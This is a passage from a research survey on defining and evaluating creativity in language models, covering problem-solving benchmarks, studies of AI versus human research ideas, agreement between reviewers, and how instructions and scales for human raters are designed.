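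GPT-4 scored highest of the models in the July 2024 study, but Lu and colleagues judged it well short of human creativity. More elaborate reasoning methods, including self-correction and planning, brought no significant improvement. The rule compares techniques one at a time, so a new combination of familiar techniques would score zero, even though combining familiar ideas is Boden's first kind of creativity.

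### Puzzles with one answer

*CresOWLve* (Ismayilzada, Cuomao and colleagues, 2026) counts a question as creative if the player must connect facts in a non-obvious way to answer it. Its questions come from "What? Where? When?", a Russian television game in which six players have 60 seconds to agree on an answer. The researchers started with 3,789 questions, removed those that needed a physical object or deep knowledge of Russian culture, and had GPT-4o separate the creative questions from the factual ones. The benchmark consists of the 2,061 creative questions, in Russian and in English translation.

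CresOWLve is scored by accuracy against an answer key, so the answers can't be novel. Ismayilzada and colleagues say they measure "process creativity, not output creativity". Among older tests, CresOWLve is closer to the Remote Associates Test than to the Alternative Uses Task, because each question has one correct answer.

In the April 2026 results, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro led with 76.0% on the English questions. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 21.0% without extended reasoning and 53.5% with a medium amount. An AI judge graded the answers, ignoring differences in spelling and format. Exact text matching lowered GPT-5.4's 53.5% to 17.8%, so even a task with one right answer needs a careful checker. Human teams answered every question at least once in the original game, which shows that the questions are solvable but not how often people solve them.

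### One batch of dough under six rules

The guide for MacGyver's checkers includes a problem in which a cook has to roll out dough evenly without a rolling pin. The cook has a full bottle of wine, a silicone spatula, a cotton towel, a two-litre water jug and a wooden cutting board. Suppose the cook did have a rolling pin, and three people proposed solutions. The first uses the pin. The second rolls the bottle over the dough. The third lays the towel on the dough and stands the full jug on top, which leaves a round dent instead of an even sheet.

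The ratings for the Alternative Uses Task below are invented, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Rule | Rolling pin | Wine bottle | Water jug |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Which is more unconventional?" | Last | Second | First |
| MacGyver's answer categories | Works, efficient | Works, efficient | Fails |
| Alternative Uses: originality, surprise, utility | 1, 1, 5 | 2, 2, 5 | 4, 4, 1 |
| CreativeMath, with the pin as the known solution | Correct, not novel | Correct, perhaps novel | Fails |
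| NeoCoder, with the pin forbidden and 30 cooks' solutions as the reference | Breaks the ban | Allowed, but new only if no cook used a bottle | Fails |
| CresOWLve, with "the wine bottle" as the answer | Wrong | Right | Wrong |

The first row uses the wording that Lu, Liu and colleagues gave their raters, and the jug scores highest even though it is useless. MacGyver's categories don't distinguish the pin from the bottle. The bottle and the jug both average 3 across the three Alternative Uses ratings. CreativeMath's judges would have to decide whether the bottle is a new method or the same method with a different cylinder. Under NeoCoder's rule all three solutions probably score zero, because at least one cook in 30 is likely to have thought of a bottle.

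### Who decides what is conventional

Rolling dough with a wine bottle is unconventional by MacGyver's definition, since wine bottles aren't designed for that. But many home cooks without a rolling pin would reach for one first. If 70 out of 100 such cooks said "a wine bottle", the answer would have a surprisal of only 0.5 bits. MacGyver's definition depends on what an object is for, while other creativity research usually measures how rare an idea is. The kappa of 0.77 shows that people can apply MacGyver's definition consistently, but it doesn't measure how rare the uses are.

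A high score on a problem-solving test can reflect recall as well as creativity. In one MacGyver problem, the task is to protect flowers from aphids with garlic, dish soap and some other objects. The human participants failed, while GPT-4 proposed crushing the garlic and soaking it in water. Tian and colleagues attribute this to the gardening knowledge the model had absorbed in training, and they found the same advantage in farming and fishing. A model trained on thousands of gardening pages may simply recall an answer that someone who has never gardened would have to work out.

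Benchmarks that compare answers with a list of human solutions avoid the question of purpose, but their results depend on how many solutions are listed. The 400 CreativeMath problems used to test models have about 1.5 known solutions each, compared with about 2.2 in the full collection. NeoCoder does much better with 30 per problem, which Lu and colleagues consider sufficient because the programs overlap so much. But a technique used by one programmer in 30 has about a 36% chance of being missing from a sample of 30 and counting as new.

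*CreativityBench* (Qian, Ha and colleagues, 2026) replaced the list of solutions with a database. The researchers used an AI-assisted process to record the parts and physical properties of about 4,000 objects, along with the uses those properties allow, which psychologists call affordances. A key, for example, can open a sealed box because its tip is rigid and sharp. The researchers worked backwards from the database to generate 14,000 tasks. Ten models often chose a plausible object, but their scores fell by more than 60% when they also had to identify the right part and property. The models also did much worse when the required use was rare.

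Using a database is an advance because it makes the reference explicit, but much of the judgement about what objects can do now comes from a language model. If two parts of an object would work equally well and the database lists only one, a good answer could lose marks. An evaluator with a smaller budget could give 100 people from the intended audience the same objects and restrictions, ask what they would try first, and call a solution unconventional if fewer than five of them gave it.

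### Whether it has to work

Most raters who had seen the dough would not call the jug creative. The standard definition, CreativeMath and NeoCoder would also exclude it. A question that asks only about unconventionality would not, which matters because language models produce many unconventional plans that don't work. When Tian and colleagues examined 200 of GPT-4's infeasible solutions, the most common error, at 42.4%, was using a tool in a physically impossible way, such as stapling duct tape over broken glass.

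Evaluators can avoid confusing effectiveness with unconventionality by scoring them separately, or by scoring unconventionality only for solutions that work. Qian and colleagues used separate scores on 100 MacGyver problems, with one AI model answering and another judging the answers on six criteria. A prompt that made the model list each tool's parts and physical properties before answering raised feasibility slightly, from 3.44 to 3.52 out of 5, and the judge preferred the answers from this prompt more often for physical accuracy (47% to 41%). The same prompt did worse on creativity. These changes are small, but a single score would have hidden that they went in opposite directions.

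A solution can also work without being worth choosing. Using the wine bottle is slightly silly when there is a rolling pin in the drawer, and clever only when there isn't. MacGyver and NeoCoder both rule out the usual solution, so there is a reason to use an unusual one. MacGyver's restrictions resemble real ones, such as a torn glove or an empty tank. NeoCoder's are arbitrary, such as a ban on for loops, and its score doesn't measure whether the replacement is as good as the loop. A reasonable definition for practical problems is therefore that, among solutions that achieve the goal, one is more creative if fewer people in a stated group would try it first, given the same objects and restrictions.

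### Creative or merely hard

Problems that block the obvious solution are usually harder. Low scores on a creativity benchmark could therefore mean that models lack creativity, or only that the problems are difficult.

Wang and colleagues tested whether selecting novel problems also selects difficult ones. From 1,000 MATH problems, they took the 200 that human annotators had rated hardest and the 200 with the most novel wording. They measured novelty by the four-word sequences in the problems and the models' answers that do not occur in the Pile. The two selections shared about 14 problems, an overlap of 0.07, while a random selection had an overlap of 0.17 with the hardest problems. The novel problems were also easier on average than the random selection, with a mean difficulty of 2.38 out of 5 compared with 2.94, and 34% of them came from the easiest level.

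The results were less clear on other datasets. On English reading exams, the overlap between novel and hard items was 0.23, compared with 0.12 for a random selection, so novel items were somewhat more likely to be hard. When the researchers defined difficulty by how often models failed, the overlap was close to chance, at 0.20 on competition mathematics problems and 0.25 on a writing benchmark.

These figures show that rare wording and difficulty are different. They are much weaker evidence on whether problems that need an unusual solution are merely hard, because the measure counts phrases. An easy sum about an unusual subject would score as novel, while a plainly worded problem that needs an ingenious trick would not. Wang and colleagues do not claim that creativity is independent of ability at a task.

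CresOWLve comes closer to the right comparison, because its factual questions come from the same game as its creative ones. Ismayilzada and colleagues balanced the two types by the game's own difficulty ratings and still found that every model did worse on the creative questions, by 6 to 17 percentage points in English. They also found that difficulty was unrelated to the number of facts or subjects in a question, or to how far apart the subjects were. They conclude that the difficulty lies in making the connection. That is plausible, but they reach it by elimination without ruling out other causes, such as the obscurity of a fact. The strongest model had the smallest English gap, and more reasoning time raised scores sharply, so general ability accounts for part of the result.

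Qian and colleagues, however, offer some evidence that their tasks are not simply hard reasoning problems. Models in OpenAI's GPT-5 family, which are strong at logical reasoning, were worse than the smaller Qwen3-32B at discovering new uses for tools. If the tasks tested only reasoning, the GPT-5 models should have done better.

MacGyver's construction shows how easily difficulty can be confused with creativity. On 200 problems, the share of GPT-4's answers that were workable and efficient fell from 39.1% to 34.7% when the researchers blocked the obvious solution, and then to 25.4% when they added distracting objects. The distractions probably left the intended solution unchanged, so they made the problem harder without making the solution more creative. With 200 problems the smaller drop could be chance, although the share of infeasible answers rose more at the first change (7.7 points)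 than at the second (4.0). A score on the final version combines the effects of both changes.

Difficulty can also distort a novelty score. In CreativeMath, the share of correct solutions that were novel rose from 55% on the easiest contest to 83% on the US Mathematical Olympiad, but the share of answers that were correct fell from 72% to 35%. Multiplying the averages gives an estimate that about 40% of all answers were both correct and novel on the easiest contest, compared with 29% on the Olympiad. Ye and colleagues suggest that harder problems push models towards creativity, but by this estimate models produced creative solutions less often on the Olympiad. Wrong arguments that reached the known result would also be more common on hard problems.

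*DeepMath-Creative* (2025), which uses problems that require the solver to construct something, reports a similar drop in scores on harder problems. It interprets success on the easier problems as recombination of memorised patterns. The scores alone can't establish that, because scores on any mathematics test would fall as the problems got harder.

To separate creativity from difficulty, an evaluator needs ordinary problems that are as hard as the unconventional ones. MacGyver could supply some of these, since 233 of its solvable problems need no unconventional use of objects. An evaluator could match them with unconventional problems that have the same number of objects and steps and that a similar share of people solve. If a model does equally well on both sets, its score reflects general problem-solving. If it does worse on the unconventional set, the difference is a reasonable estimate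 of its functional fixedness relative to the people whose solve rates were used for the matching.

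## Defining creativity in research ideas

A creative research idea is both new and valuable. Finding out whether an idea works can take months, so people who review proposals have to predict its value. They usually predict several things at once: whether the problem matters, whether the method will work, whether anyone has the time and equipment to try it, and how much other researchers would care about the result. Experts disagree a great deal about novelty, even though it depends only on what people have already published, and some apparently new ideas turn out to be old ones in different words.

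### The questions reviewers answer

Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, wrote one of the most detailed review forms for research ideas. Their reviewers answered five questions on scales from 1 to 10, with descriptions attached to most of the scores:

- Novelty is whether the idea is "creative and different from existing works on the topic". Anything that appeared online before July 2024 counts as existing work.
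- Feasibility is whether a typical computer-science PhD student could carry out the idea in one to two months with limited computing hardware.
- Expected effectiveness is how likely the idea is to work well, for example by beating existing methods.
- Excitement is how "exciting and impactful" the idea would be "if executed as a full project".
- The overall score runs from a waste of students' time (1) to the top 5% of published ideas on the topic at major AI conferences (10).

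The word "creative" appears in the definition of novelty, so a reviewer who thinks creativity includes usefulness could count usefulness toward the novelty score. The scale also encourages this. A 5 means the idea differs from existing ones but "not enough to turn into a new paper", and a 6 means it probably differs enough. Whether a difference deserves a paper depends partly on how much it matters.

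Under the definition of excitement, reviewers suppose that someone has carried out the idea. A method that would transform the field if it worked, but almost certainly won't work, can therefore score high for excitement and low for expected effectiveness.

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *InsightPro*, divide the ground differently. They built a database of findings and open problems from 256,227 AI papers and tested whether it helps AI agents propose research. They score the proposals on six dimensions, five of which are in this table:

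| Dimension | What the judge considers | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution | What new understanding, method or capability the idea could add | The closest prior work |
| Importance | Whether the problem is worth solving | The needs of the field |
| Conceptual novelty | Whether the idea offers "an inspiring new perspective" | Whatever the judge already knows |
| Literature novelty | Which existing mechanisms the idea goes beyond | Related papers that a search has found |
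| Soundness | Whether the core argument holds | The idea's own assumptions |

The sixth dimension, proposal quality, averages scores for qualities such as clarity and specificity. Feasibility has no score of its own, and judges are not supposed to lower an idea's soundness score just because it would be expensive to try.

The word "contribution" is especially easy to misread because evaluations define it differently, so two contribution scores can rank the same ideas differently. ICLR, whose decisions Lu and colleagues used as labels for creativity, includes the importance of the question in its contribution score. Liu, Yang and colleagues score importance separately, so their contribution score is closer to what Si and colleagues call novelty.

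### AI and human ideas in 2024

Si and colleagues wrote their form for the first large comparison of research ideas by experts and by a language model. Their field was natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with text, and they limited the ideas to new ways of prompting language models, so that researchers could later try them cheaply. The study went as follows:

1. Forty-nine NLP researchers each chose one of seven topics, such as factual accuracy or computer code, and had ten days to write one idea.
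2. An agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet searched for papers on the same topics and generated 4,000 short ideas per topic. It removed near-duplicates, expanded the rest into proposals and ranked them in pairwise contests.
3. The first author also picked a set of 49 ideas by hand from the agent's output. This set shared 17 ideas with the agent's own top 49.
4. Every proposal followed one template, and a language model rewrote them all in the same style. In a small check, experts could not tell human ideas from AI ones any better than by guessing.
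5. Seventy-nine reviewers wrote 298 reviews without knowing where the ideas came from.

| Average score | Human ideas | AI ideas | AI ideas picked by a researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.84 | 5.64 | 5.81 |
| Excitement | 4.55 | 5.19 | 5.46 |
| Feasibility | 6.61 | 6.34 | 6.44 |
| Expected effectiveness | 5.13 | 5.47 | 5.55 |
| Overall | 4.68 | 4.85 | 5.34 |

The AI ideas scored statistically significantly higher on novelty whether the researchers counted each review, each idea or each reviewer as one data point. The evidence that they were more exciting was weaker, and their slightly lower feasibility score could easily be due to chance. Even the AI ideas averaged less than 6 for novelty, the score at which an idea probably differs enough from existing work for a new paper.

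The design favoured the agent in one respect, because the agent submitted its best ideas out of thousands while each researcher submitted one, after an average of 5.5 hours of work. Thirty-seven of the 49 researchers came up with their idea on the spot, and on average they placed it in the top 43% of their own past ideas. The study therefore compares a system's selected ideas with experts' ordinary ones. Its results also come from a 2024 model, although later researchers still use the ratings to test automatic judges.

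Si and colleagues also found that the overall score correlated at 0.85 with excitement, 0.73 with novelty and 0.64 with expected effectiveness, but only 0.10 with feasibility. Feasibility scores varied as widely as the others, so a lack of variation does not explain the low correlation. Reviewers didn't seem to hold impracticality against an idea. The figure for excitement is probably inflated, because both the excitement scale and the overall scale mention acceptance at a major AI conference. Still, an evaluator who used the overall score as a measure of creativity would mostly be measuring how exciting the ideas sounded.

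### What happened when researchers tried the ideas

Si, Hashimoto and Yang followed up in *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025) by recruiting experienced researchers to carry out 43 of the ideas, 19 from humans and 24 from the AI agent. They assigned each researcher a random idea from that person's preferred topics and allowed three months to run the experiments and write a short paper. The researchers spent 103 hours on average and could change details such as the datasets but not the method itself. A panel of 58 reviewers then scored the papers and code, again without knowing whether each idea came from a human or the AI.

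| Average score | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas on all four measures before the experiments and lower on all four afterwards. When each project's scores are averaged, the human ideas' final lead is not statistically significant on any measure, but the AI ideas' larger fall is significant on all four. The evidence that the AI ideas lost their advantage is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they ended up worse. The 24 AI ideas had scored slightly higher in the first round than AI ideas in general (6.00 for expected effectiveness, compared with about 5.5), so some fall on a second rating was likely,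 but not one of 1.9 points.

The fall in novelty scores is the strangest result, because trying an idea doesn't change what other people had published before it. Work published between the two reviews would have lowered the human ideas' scores too, but those barely moved. The first panel's novelty scores for the AI ideas probably also reflected something else, such as promise. One early reviewer reasoned that "Assuming the experiments are successful and thorough, it would be a solid paper". After the experiments, almost every reviewer took the results into account, and many noticed missing comparisons or high computing costs that the first panel had overlooked.

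Some of the AI ideas were also impractical to carry out as proposed. In six of them, the agent proposed that native speakers or other people evaluate the output, but the researchers used an automatic judge instead to save time and money. Leaving out those six ideas did not change the conclusions.

Scores given before the experiments mostly predicted later scores only weakly, and for the AI ideas, excitement beforehand was moderately negatively correlated with excitement afterwards. All 43 projects concerned prompting, and results might differ in a field with slower or more expensive experiments. Within these limits, the study is strong evidence against using reviewers' predictions as a proxy for an idea's value.

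### How far experts agree

*Navigating Ideation Space* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compared the novelty scores that different reviewers gave to each of 98 ideas from the 2024 study. Two reviewers gave the same score 19.6% of the time and came within one point of each other 49.1% of the time. Their scores differed by an average of 1.8 points on the ten-point scale.

If the experts had drawn their scores at random from a bell curve with the same spread as the real scores, they would have matched exactly about 15% of the time and come within one point about 44% of the time. They actually agreed only slightly more often than that. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was about 0.24 to 0.26.

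Si and colleagues found similarly low agreement when they split each idea's reviewers into two halves and checked whether both halves placed the idea near the same end of the ranking, top or bottom. The halves agreed 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Agreement was 66.0% in a 2021 experiment at NeurIPS, another leading machine-learning conference, and 71.9% for ICLR 2024 submissions about language models. Si and colleagues think agreement was higher at the conferences because reviewers there can see experimental results, which is plausible given what happened when people tried the ideas.

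Reviewers agree little on single ideas, but their ratings can still be used to compare groups. The average of more than 100 reviews has a margin of error of about a third of a point, so a gap of 0.8 in novelty is detectable. The ratings are a poor basis for choosing between two individual ideas, because each has only two to four reviews.

The InsightPro study reports much better agreement. Three experts scored 72 ideas, one from each of six AI systems in each of 12 research areas. The correlation between experts averaged 0.57 across the six dimensions. GPT-6 Astra, one of the study's two AI judges, had a correlation of 0.59 with the experts, while the weakest judge tested reached 0.43. Agreement was lowest on soundness for both people and AI judges.

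Liu, Yang and colleagues conclude that GPT-6 Astra agrees with the experts about as well as they agree with each other. This may slightly overstate the model's performance. If they compared it with the average of the three experts, an equally good fourth expert would have reached about 0.67, because averaging removes some of each person's quirks. The sample is also small, and the ideas kept the format of the system that produced them, so some of the agreement may reflect shared reactions to the six systems' styles. Si and colleagues' ideas were all in one style, and dozens of people rated them. These differences could account for much of the gap between the two studies, so the higher figure is not evidence that experts have become better at recognising novelty.

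### Searching for prior work

A reviewer's memory covers only a small part of the literature. Si and colleagues encouraged their reviewers to search online, and 80 of the 298 reviews included links to existing papers as evidence that an idea was not new. But the average review took 32 minutes, which is not long to read a proposal, give it five scores and search for obscure earlier work.

Gupta and Pruthi showed in 2025 how much it matters what reviewers are asked to do. They gave 13 experts 50 AI-written research documents and asked them to look for similar existing work, instead of asking how novel the documents seemed. The experts judged that 24% of the documents either paraphrased earlier work, matching its method step by step, or borrowed heavily from it. A reviewer who didn't know the earlier work could have rated such a document highly novel in good faith.

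Software can do some of this searching. Liu, Shen and colleagues score an idea's novelty in three steps:

1. A language model breaks the idea into separate claims about its background, problem, reasoning, method and expected contribution.
2. For each claim, the system searches 259,340 AI papers for the closest match. It has separate embeddings for problems, methods and findings, so a paper with the same method can turn up even if it tackles a different problem.
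3. The system subtracts the average similarity of these matches from 1. Claims that connect many others count for more.

If s is a claim's similarity to its closest match and w is its weight, the formula is

novelty = 1 − Σ (s × w) / Σ w

Unlike a single overall rating, the separate searches can show which part of an idea is new. But the method treats a failed search as evidence of novelty, so it can overrate an old idea that has a new name. One of the human and AI ideas from the 2024 study proposed "probabilistic opinion pooling", a way of combining conflicting sources when answering a question. Statisticians have long known the technique as linear opinion pooling. The search missed this, and the system gave the idea 9.79 out of 10 for novelty, while the experts had given it 5.67.

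Across 93 ideas, the system's scores had a correlation of 0.37 with the experts' average novelty scores. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 language model reached 0.43 without search, using the same instructions as the experts. Liu, Shen and colleagues underestimate the practical limit when they argue that 0.37 approaches it because experts disagree so much. The average of two or three reviewers is steadier than any one reviewer's score, so even with an alpha of about 0.25, a perfect measure could reach a correlation of about 0.65 with that average.

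Ideas can also duplicate each other. Si and colleagues' agent generated 4,000 short ideas on each topic, but only about 200 remained after the team removed those with an embedding similarity above 0.8 to an earlier one. Some of the remaining ideas may still be duplicates. For example, the paper includes "Quantum Superposition Confidence Prompting" and "Quantum Superposition Prompting", which count as different ideas because their similarity is 0.77.

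*Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) reports the same narrowness when models' ideas are compared with published research. The researchers identified the earlier papers that had probably inspired each human paper, then gave language models those papers' titles and summaries and asked for a new idea. The models' ideas clustered around a few kinds of opportunity and research approach, while the human papers were more varied. The diversity of a set of ideas therefore needs its own score here too.

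### LiveIdeaBench's five dimensions

Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating LLMs' Divergent Thinking Capabilities for Scientific Idea Generation with Minimal Context*, built a benchmark called LiveIdeaBench that gives a model much less to work with. The model receives one scientific keyword, such as "ecotoxicology", and has to propose an idea in about 100 words. In the version with results from early 2025, 41 models responded to 1,180 keywords from 22 fields. Other language models judged the ideas on five dimensions, which Ruan and colleagues base on Guilford's theory of divergent thinking:

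- Originality, feasibility and clarity are each the average score of three AI judges, drawn at random from a panel of ten. A model never judges its own ideas.
- Fluency measures how different a model's ideas for the same keyword are from one another. A single judge gives a grade from D, for ideas that are academically identical, to A, for different ideas about different problems. The grades convert to 1, 4, 7 and 10 points.
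- Flexibility measures consistency across keywords. Ruan and colleagues average the other four scores for each keyword, then take the 30th percentile, the level that a model exceeds on about 70% of keywords.

Two of these names will mislead anyone who knows the older tests. Fluency here is a form of diversity across a set of ideas, not a count of them, and a model could get a high flexibility score by producing one solid type of idea for every keyword.

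The prompt tells the models that good scientific ideas "address meaningful problems in the field", but none of the five dimensions measures this, so an original, feasible and clearly written idea about a trivial question loses no points. The judges also don't search the literature, so their originality scores depend on their existing knowledge. Ruan and colleagues acknowledge that a judge may misjudge unfamiliar concepts. They found encouraging agreement between the judges and human experts, particularly on originality, but checked this in only one of the benchmark's many subjects, partial differential equations.

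Models' scores on LiveIdeaBench correlated only weakly with their scores on LiveBench, a test of general abilities such as reasoning and coding. The correlation was 0.36, with a confidence interval from 0.02 to 0.62. Ruan and colleagues take this as evidence that generating scientific ideas is a distinct capability. It could also come from noise in the scores or from a benchmark that rewards a certain style of short proposal. Their conclusion would be more convincing if LiveIdeaBench scores predicted which ideas work.

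### Letting the experiment decide

In some research tasks, experiments run fast enough to test every idea. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Creativity of Frontier LLMs in Automated Research*, used a project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy in which an agent tries to improve a small program that trains a language model. The agent proposes a change, edits the program and runs it. If the trained model predicts text better than before, the change becomes part of the new baseline. Otherwise the agent discards it and tries another.

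Zhao and colleagues let six models make 100 attempts each and calculated four scores, all of them proportions of the 100 attempts:

| Score | An attempt counts if | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| Valueness | The change improves the baseline | 0.22 to 0.28 |
| Exact-match novelty | The agent has not already set the same variables to the same values | 0.84 to 0.96 |
| Variable-level novelty | The agent has not already changed the same variable or combination of variables | 0.22 to 0.48 |
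| Historical novelty | The model's reasoning does not attribute the idea to a specific outside source | 0.85 to 0.94 |

The value score doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, which is a major advantage over expert predictions. But it counts improvements without measuring their size, so a model that made 28 tiny gains would beat one that made 22 large ones. Models with more successful changes tended to improve the program less overall (a correlation of −0.63), although with only six models this could easily be chance.

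Zhao and colleagues found that variable-level novelty had the strongest correlation with the final improvement (0.79), though it narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.063). Changes to new variables made up 37% of attempts and 63% of the total improvement. Timing may explain part of that. An agent's first change to a variable always comes before its later ones, so new variables are more common early in a run, when the program probably has more obvious faults to fix. They did not test whether pushing a model to explore more widely would improve its results.

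Historical novelty is the least convincing score. Zhao and colleagues took the idea from Boden's historical creativity, but their measure only checks whether the model names a source. A model that reused a trick from a paper without naming it would get full credit, as would every unattributed copy that Gupta and Pruthi's experts found. Scores near 0.9 therefore reflect how models explain themselves more than how often they invent something. Two of the six models have no historical-novelty scores because their raw reasoning was unavailable.

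Another way to test the value of research ideas is to compare them with papers published later. Liu, Yang and colleagues gave AI systems only literature from before a cutoff date, asked for up to ten ideas on a topic, and had AI judges compare the ideas with 69 papers that appeared afterwards. Their best system found the same research direction as the real paper about 79% of the time with GPT-6 Astra as judge and 68% with Claude Opus 5.5. It found the same or a closely related mechanism 21% and 11% of the time, respectively. This method tests whether a system can have ideas that researchers later thought worth pursuing. It can't recognize a good idea that nobody else has had yet, and the models may have seen some of the target papers in training.

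Outcome measures suit fields where an experiment takes minutes and a single number shows whether it succeeded. They are less suited to ideas whose main benefit is understanding. An experiment that disproves a popular assumption may not improve on any baseline, and it would then be a failure by Zhao and colleagues' valueness score.

### What contribution and novelty each leave out

Suppose a researcher takes an established way of getting chatbots to admit ignorance, tests it in 40 languages and finds that it fails in half of them. Reviewers looking for a new method would find none, but anyone who uses the technique outside English needs the result. A contribution score can reward this work because it covers new understanding as well as new methods. Si and colleagues excluded analysis papers like this from their study because they considered judgements of them very subjective.

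Requiring a contribution also rules out ideas that differ only trivially from earlier work. A proposal that adds an unusual step to a familiar method may have no exact precedent and still add nothing useful. Some of the human ideas in the 2024 study were instead weak on novelty and strong on usefulness, and one reviewer wrote, "I don't think this will be a groundbreaking finding, but it will probably work."

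Judging ideas by novelty can give credit to those whose benefits are absent or still unclear, such as Saccheri's failed proof. Liu, Yang and colleagues similarly say that an idea can be highly inspiring even if its core mechanism already exists in the literature, and their conceptual novelty score rewards these ideas. This kind of score may help someone looking for inspiration, but it is the wrong evidence for a claim that an AI system has discovered something.

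AI systems can rank differently on novelty than on contribution. When GPT-6 Astra generated and judged the ideas, an existing system called ResearchAgent beat the InsightPro team's single-agent system on literature novelty, 58.5 to 57.7 out of 100, but scored lower on contribution, 3.02 to 3.35 out of 5. With Claude Opus 5.5 as judge, the two systems tied on literature novelty and ResearchAgent again scored lower on contribution.

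Proposal length also affects the scores differently. Liu, Yang and colleagues had their systems expand short idea summaries into full research plans without changing the core idea. Literature novelty rose by two to three points out of 100 under both judges. Contribution changed by at most 0.14 points out of 5, falling with one judge and rising slightly with the other. The longer plans probably made differences from earlier work easier to see, although the systems could also search for more evidence while writing them. In the 2024 study, the AI proposals averaged 1,186 words and the human ones 902, so length may have contributed a little to the AI ideas' lead in novelty.

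A definition of creativity in research ideas must therefore include both properties and specify a date and a field. It might read: "A research idea is creative to the extent that its central method or claim does not appear in work published before a stated date and its success would change what researchers in a stated field know or can do." Under this definition, the 40-language study qualifies because of its claim, and the renamed opinion-pooling method gets no credit for its name. Feasibility and expected effectiveness should be scored separately from creativity because they are predictions that anyone who tries the idea can replace with results.

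## Writing the instructions for raters and running the panel

Raters see a definition of creativity only in their instructions. Before scoring begins, the evaluator has to decide whether to define creativity, what scale to use, how to prepare the raters, what to hide from them and how many to hire.

### Whether to define creativity

Amabile's Consensual Assessment Technique deliberately gives judges no definition. Hennessey, Amabile and Mueller (2011), in *Consensual Assessment*, argue that it may be impossible to state final, objective criteria for creativity, but that people familiar with a field recognise it and agree about it. They compare it with physical attractiveness. The technique has five conditions:

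1. Judges know the field well enough to have formed their own standards, and have roughly equal experience. Children and adults have both rated paper collages reliably, but physics would need a much narrower group.
2. Judges work alone. The researcher does not train them to agree, give them criteria or let them confer.
3. Judges compare the products with each other, not with the greatest works in the field.
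4. Each judge sees the products in a different random order.
5. If nobody has used the technique on this task before, judges also rate technical quality and, where it makes sense, aesthetic appeal. The researcher can then check that "creative" doesn't just mean "well made".

Because judges compare products within a set, the scores apply only to that set. Cseh and Jeffries, in *A scattered CAT*, describe them as relative to the sample, the time and the place. A 4 in one batch is not comparable with a 4 in another, so an evaluator who adds a new model later must get the old outputs rated again alongside the new ones.

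The main argument for leaving creativity undefined is that experts know things about their field that no rubric writer has put into words. The technique also works in different countries. Hennessey and colleagues report that teachers in the United States, Saudi Arabia, China and South Korea showed high agreement when they rated local children's collages and stories without imported scoring criteria.

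The main argument against letting judges use their own standards of creativity is that nobody can tell what they rewarded. Earlier research, which Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) build on in *Why Large Language Models and Humans Converge and Diverge in Evaluating Creativity*, found 26 standards that people use to judge creativity. Some, such as rarity and feasibility, belong to the standard definition, but others, such as whether a product has a well-known brand name or is fashionable, do not. Two panels could each agree among themselves while rewarding quite different things.

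Evaluators of AI systems usually want to know whether a system's outputs are new, valuable or both, so giving raters definitions of those properties suits them better. If they need a rating of overall creativity to weight the two, they can still ask for it as the last question, without defining it.

Studies that cite the Consensual Assessment Technique don't always follow it, so readers should check the instructions and procedure each study used. In *Targeted dream incubation at sleep onset increases post-sleep creative performance*, three trained raters scored stories and then discussed their differences until their scores were within two points of each other. The paper cites the technique for this step, although judges using the technique are not allowed to confer.

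### What the wording changes

Psychologists who score the Alternative Uses Task often tell raters that creative ideas are uncommon, remote and clever. *Exposure to nature versus relaxation during lunch breaks and recovery from work* defines "remote" as far from everyday uses such as building a house with bricks, and counts ideas as "clever" if they seem insightful, funny, fitting or smart. The paper calls the result an originality score, but raters who follow these instructions will also give credit for fit, which is part of value.

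Small additions to such instructions can have the same effect as a scoring formula. In *Investigating age-related differences in semantic control mechanisms involved in creative cognition*, the researchers told 80 raters that strength in one of the three qualities could balance weakness in another, which works like taking a mean. In *Controlling stimulus ambiguity reduces spurious creative ideation variance*, raters flagged impossible uses and scored the rest on a scale from common to highly original. The researchers excluded the flagged uses, so possibility acted as a gate. The same clever but impossible use for a bucket could get a good score in the first study and no score in the second.

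Hass, Rivera and Silvia (2018), in *On the Dependability and Feasibility of Layperson Ratings of Divergent Thinking*, left the word "creativity" out of their rating scale because people have their own ideas of what it means. They recruited raters through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and used a five-point scale from "very obvious" to "very imaginative". The description of the top score also mentions putting the object in a new context when the task is to think of uses for an object, and detail when the task is to imagine consequences, such as what would happen if people no longer needed sleep. The raters knew the scales were meant to measure creativity, so their own ideas of it may still have had some influence.

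The property being judged also affects how well lay raters match experts. Kaufman, Baer and colleagues (2008), in *A Comparison of Expert and Nonexpert Raters Using the Consensual Assessment Technique*, describe a 1996 study of student art in which the scores of experts and interested non-experts were correlated for originality but not for craftsmanship or quality. This supports asking lay raters about originality and treating their ratings of craft with more caution.

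None of these studies gave matched panels the same answers with different instructions, so they show that the wording varies but not how much it changes the scores. An evaluator can measure this with a small test in which two halves of a panel rate the same 50 outputs, each half using a different version of the question. If the two halves rank the outputs differently, the evaluator has to decide which version matches the claim. AI judges can also be sensitive to wording, so the test is worth repeating if they replace people.

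The instructions to the people and models producing the answers also matter. Hennessey and colleagues note that people score higher on creativity tests just from being told that creative answers will be valued. This is another reason to give people and models the same prompt.

### Scales, pairs and anchors

Raters can score each output on a scale or choose between two outputs. A weakness of scales is that some raters score more generously than others. Hass and colleagues had three raters score 2,091 responses. Differences in generosity accounted for 27% of the variation in scores when participants listed uses for objects and 57% when they imagined consequences. Disagreement about which participants did better accounted for only 1% and 3%, so the raters ranked people in much the same order.

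When every rater scores every output, differences in the raters' generosity cancel out in the comparison between models. If one rater scores model A and another scores model B, a gap between the models' scores may only mean that one rater is more generous. Pairwise choice avoids this problem because even a rater who likes everything has to pick one of the two outputs.

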